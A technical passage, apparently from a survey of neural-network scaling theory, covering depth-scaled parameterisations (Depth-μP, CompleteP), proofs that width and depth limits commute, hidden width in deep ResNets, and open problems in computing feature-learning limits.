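μP is a rule for width at fixed depth. To extend it, take a residual network with one weight matrix per block and multiply each block's output by a power of the depth:

$$z^{l}=z^{l-1}+L^{-\alpha}\,W^{l}\phi(z^{l-1}).$$

At initialisation the blocks' contributions are independent, so their variances add up to order $L\cdot L^{-2\alpha}$, which is finite and nonzero when $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Training changes the blocks' contributions in a coordinated way, so these changes add up directly and each must be of order $1/L$. Under gradient descent, the multiplier $1/\sqrt L$ produces changes of this size because it enters once in the gradient and again when the changed weight acts on the signal, and $(1/\sqrt L)^2=1/L$. The same multiplier therefore keeps both signals and updates finite with no change to the learning rate.

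Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so the multiplier enters only once. The learning rate must therefore scale as $L^{\alpha-1}$, which is $1/\sqrt L$ for $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and constant for $\alpha=1$.

Two papers from 2023 combined the $1/\sqrt L$ multiplier with μP. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) reports that the best settings were highly consistent across width and depth for several architectures and datasets. Its theory, derived with methods from physics rather than by formal proof, describes an infinitely wide and deep network that still learns features. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) calls the combination Depth-μP and finds that it works for blocks with one weight matrix but not for blocks in general. For linear residual networks, *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) compares the theory with experiments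 on reusing learning rates. The transfer succeeds with the multiplier, but without it activity diverges with depth at a fixed learning rate and the transfer fails.

### Width and depth in either order

In plain networks, the order in which width and depth go to infinity matters. Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, proved that the order does not matter for suitably scaled residual networks at initialisation.

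The size of the random errors explains the difference. In a linear version of the residual network above with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, one block changes the squared length of the signal by a random relative amount with variance about $4/(nL)$. Over $L$ blocks this adds up to $4/n$, whatever the depth. In a plain critical ReLU network, the corresponding total is $5L/n$. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, the total is 0.04 for the residual network and 5 for the plain one.

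The proof treats depth as time. A random matrix divided by $\sqrt L$ is like the step of a random walk over a time of $1/L$, so a deep network approximates a continuous random process. The approximation error is of order $1/\sqrt L$, with a constant that does not depend on the width, so the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits can be taken in either order. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) generalises the result to other branch scalings, but leaves open whether it still holds after training.

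Training makes the proof harder because each block's gradient contains the weights of all the others, so the blocks are no longer independent after one step. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) proves that, for linear networks with $1/\sqrt L$ branches, the output after any fixed number of gradient steps converges in probability to the same value however $n$ and $L$ grow. For one training example with label $y$ and an input of mean square $q_0$, this limit after the first step is $\eta\,y\,q_0\,e$. The factor $e$ appears because each of the $L$ blocks multiplies the signal's variance by $1+1/L$.

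At any fixed width, the mean square of the output after a single training step diverges with depth because of extremely rare initializations. If the same diagonal weight happens to be large in every block, the signal and the gradients grow exponentially with depth. One step then makes every block's matrix exponentially large, and the product of $L$ such matrices is of order $e^{cL^2}$ for some constant $c$. The probability of such an initialization also falls exponentially in $L^2$, but not fast enough to offset this growth.

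Gradient clipping, a common practice that caps the total size of an update, removes the problem. Zhang and Hayou proved that, with clipping, the root-mean-square error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt L$. In their experiments, the error from finite depth fell faster, roughly as $1/L$, while the error from finite width followed $1/\sqrt n$. They trained networks with width-to-depth ratios from $1/2$ to 20 on synthetic data and a particle-physics benchmark, and the outputs approached a common value as the networks grew. The same happened over ten updates with five non-linear activation functions, which the theorem does not cover.

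### The dispute over the exponent

*Tensor Programs VI* favours $\alpha=\tfrac12$ because this exponent keeps features diverse across layers. The signal then changes with depth like a random walk, so over 1% of the layers it moves about 10% as far as it does over all of them. With $\alpha=1$, the signal changes smoothly with depth, so neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing and 1% of the layers contribute about 1% of the movement.

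Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argued for $\alpha=1$ on the grounds that $\alpha=\tfrac12$ makes the inside of each block lazy. Consider a block with two weights and a single neuron, $h\mapsto h+L^{-\alpha}w_2w_1h$. For the block to contribute its share of $1/L$, each weight must change by order $L^{\alpha-1}$. The change in the block's output then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{L^{-\alpha}\,(w_2\,\Delta w_1+w_1\,\Delta w_2)\,h}_{\text{order }1/L}\;+\;\underbrace{L^{-\alpha}\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\,h}_{\text{order }L^{\alpha-2}}.$$

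A linear approximation of the block at its starting weights captures only the left-hand part. The other part is smaller by a factor of $L^{\alpha-1}$. For $\alpha=\tfrac12$, this factor is $1/\sqrt L$, so with 100 layers the other part is of order a tenth of the linear part. In the infinite-depth limit, each block then learns only as its linear approximation would, even though the network as a whole learns features. For $\alpha=1$, both parts are of order $1/L$ at any depth. The same argument applies to any block of fixed depth, including attention.

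This argument does not apply to a block with one weight matrix, because such a block is already linear in its weights. The theory of Depth-μP covers these blocks, but each transformer block contains several weight matrices.

With $\alpha=1$, the NTK at initialisation is that of a shallow network, so a fixed-kernel theory would predict no benefit from the extra layers. When the features can change, the coordinated updates of $L$ blocks add up to a finite effect, so the initial kernel does not reliably indicate the best exponent.

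Dey and colleagues used the name CompleteP for the complete set of rules with $\alpha=1$, which also covers biases, layer normalisation, weight decay and a small constant in Adam. They tested it on Pre-Norm transformers that generate text, with depths from 2 to 128 layers. When they trained each model on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed the same at all depths only with CompleteP. With longer training, at 20 tokens per parameter, all the methods were less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest loss.

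The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that convert between words and vectors. Dey and colleagues compared them with μP without any depth scaling:

| 1.5 billion parameters (2025) | μP | $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | CompleteP, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32 layers, width 1,984:** validation loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Compute saved relative to μP | – | −19.6% | 11.8% |
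| Average accuracy on six language tests | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| **179 layers, width 832:** validation loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Compute saved relative to μP | – | −23.7% | 34.4% |
| Average accuracy on six language tests | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

The deeper models were worse under every rule, so CompleteP did not make extreme depth desirable at this size. But it kept the loss within 1% of the best for models only about 12 times as wide as they were deep, compared with 39 times under μP. Such narrow models can suit hardware with little memory, because it can load one layer at a time.

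Dey and colleagues tuned the settings on two-layer models and reused them in deeper ones, and they attributed μP's growing disadvantage with depth to settings that no longer fitted. Retuning the 179-layer μP model might therefore remove part of the 34% compute saving, though transfer is meant to make retuning unnecessary. The estimates of compute saved also depend on a scaling curve fitted to three model sizes.

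The results for $\alpha=\tfrac12$ are harder to reconcile with the successful transfers of 2023. The laziness argument concerns a limit that sets in slowly. At 32 layers, the neglected part is still of order 18% of the linear one. The argument therefore implies that the best settings drift gradually as depth grows, rather than that transfer fails suddenly. How visible the drift is probably depends on the architecture and the length of training.

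### Deep networks with narrow blocks

Theorems about training with $\alpha=1$ also support the claim that depth can replace width inside the blocks. In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, Chizat (2025) distinguished the width $n$ of the signal that passes between blocks from the number $M$ of hidden neurons inside each block. As the depth grows while $n$ stays fixed, the network trains as if its blocks were infinitely wide, whatever $M$ is.

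With $\alpha=1$, neighbouring blocks act on nearly the same signal, so their neurons are like samples from one slowly changing distribution. The signal averages over $LM$ neurons in total, not only over the $M$ neurons of one block. If each block's output is a sum over its neurons multiplied by a constant over $LM$, the gap between the network's output and its limit after a fixed number of steps is of order

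$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}},$$

with constants that depend on $n$. If those constants were 1, a network with 100 blocks of one hidden neuron each would have an error of about 0.11, and 100 neurons per block would reduce it to 0.02. For blocks with one hidden layer, Chizat made the dependence on the signal's width explicit, replacing the second term with $\sqrt{n/(LM)}$. At this scale, the blocks also remain non-linear in their parameters in the limit, which is the property that Dey and colleagues wanted.

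*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) gives the first proof that training converges as $L$, $M$ and $n$ all grow, not necessarily in proportion, while the network still learns features. According to Zhang and Hayou, it also shows that the order of the limits does not matter during training for $\alpha=1$. The limit for $\alpha=1$ follows an ordinary differential equation, whereas $\alpha=\tfrac12$ leads to a random process, so Zhang and Hayou needed different methods for their proof with $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

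### Weights that act forwards and backwards

Treating the backward weights as independent of the forward ones gives the right answer for wide networks at initialisation. During training the two become dependent, and the term $A$ in the mean-field equations represents this dependence. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) studies how the dependence changes as depth grows, for residual networks with one matrix per block and $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

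At initialisation, reusing the forward weights in the backward pass provably changes each gradient coordinate by a mean squared amount of order $1/n$, uniformly over depth. After one training step, infinite width no longer removes the effect. The update in block $l-1$ adds a multiple of the gradient at that level to the signal, and that gradient contains $(W^l)^\top$ from backpropagation through block $l$. The next forward pass multiplies the signal by $W^l$ again, producing $W^l(W^l)^\top$, which is close to the identity on average instead of averaging to zero. This adds a systematic term to the forward signal.

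Depth makes this term small. An ordinary update in one block contributes order $1/L$. The extra term has two further factors of $1/\sqrt L$, one from each passage through block $l$, so it is of order $1/L^2$. Summed over all blocks, the extra terms contribute only order $1/L$ to a signal of order 1. In the limit of infinite depth, one can again treat the backward weights as independent copies. Yao and colleagues used this to derive a simpler pair of equations for the signals and gradients.

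They checked the approximation by training two versions of networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10. In one, the backward pass used the true weights. In the other, it used an independent random copy of the initial weights, which then received the same updates. Under Depth-μP, the two versions had nearly the same losses even at moderate depths. Plain networks and residual networks without depth scaling showed no such agreement.

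The proof takes width to infinity before depth. It assumes that the signals at different training steps do not become degenerate and that the limiting equations have a solution. It covers training on one example at a time for a fixed number of steps, and excludes transformers and Adam. Yao and colleagues left open whether losing the dependence between the two passes helps or harms learning.

### What remains too hard to compute

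The feature-learning limits have no formula as simple as kernel regression with the fixed NTK, except in special cases such as the linear network above. Bordelon and Pehlevan's algorithm must store the kernels for every pair of examples at every pair of time steps, so $N$ examples and $T$ steps require memory of order $N^2T^2$ and time of order $N^3T^3$. With 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, one such kernel has $2.5\times10^{15}$ entries and takes up about 10 petabytes, compared with 10 gigabytes for the NTK. Solving the theory takes less compute than training the network only if the width is much larger than $NT$, which is 50 million here. Projecting the gradients, which changes the training method, has made an infinite-width calculation possible on all of CIFAR-10.

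Zhang and Hayou proved that a limit exists, but in their experiments they had to estimate its value by averaging the outputs of their largest networks. Yarotsky and colleagues write that explicit solutions are known for only a few kinds of large-scale limit, and that a complete classification with non-linear solutions is still an open problem for neural networks. Their method gives explicit loss curves for some models that approximate tables of numbers.

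Most of these theorems also assume a fixed number of training steps as the network grows, and the mean-field theory fixes the number of examples as well. Large language models, however, are trained on more data as they get bigger. CompleteP's rules worked at 20 tokens per parameter, but their derivation assumes a fixed number of tokens. Huang and Deng identify the effects of finite width and finite data as the main open area beyond these idealised limits.

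The limits also do not fully explain hyperparameter transfer, their main practical use. If a small and a large network were both close to the same limit, they would share the same best learning rate and the same loss. In practice, the larger network usually has a lower loss, yet the best learning rate still carries over. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* lists this as an open theoretical problem.
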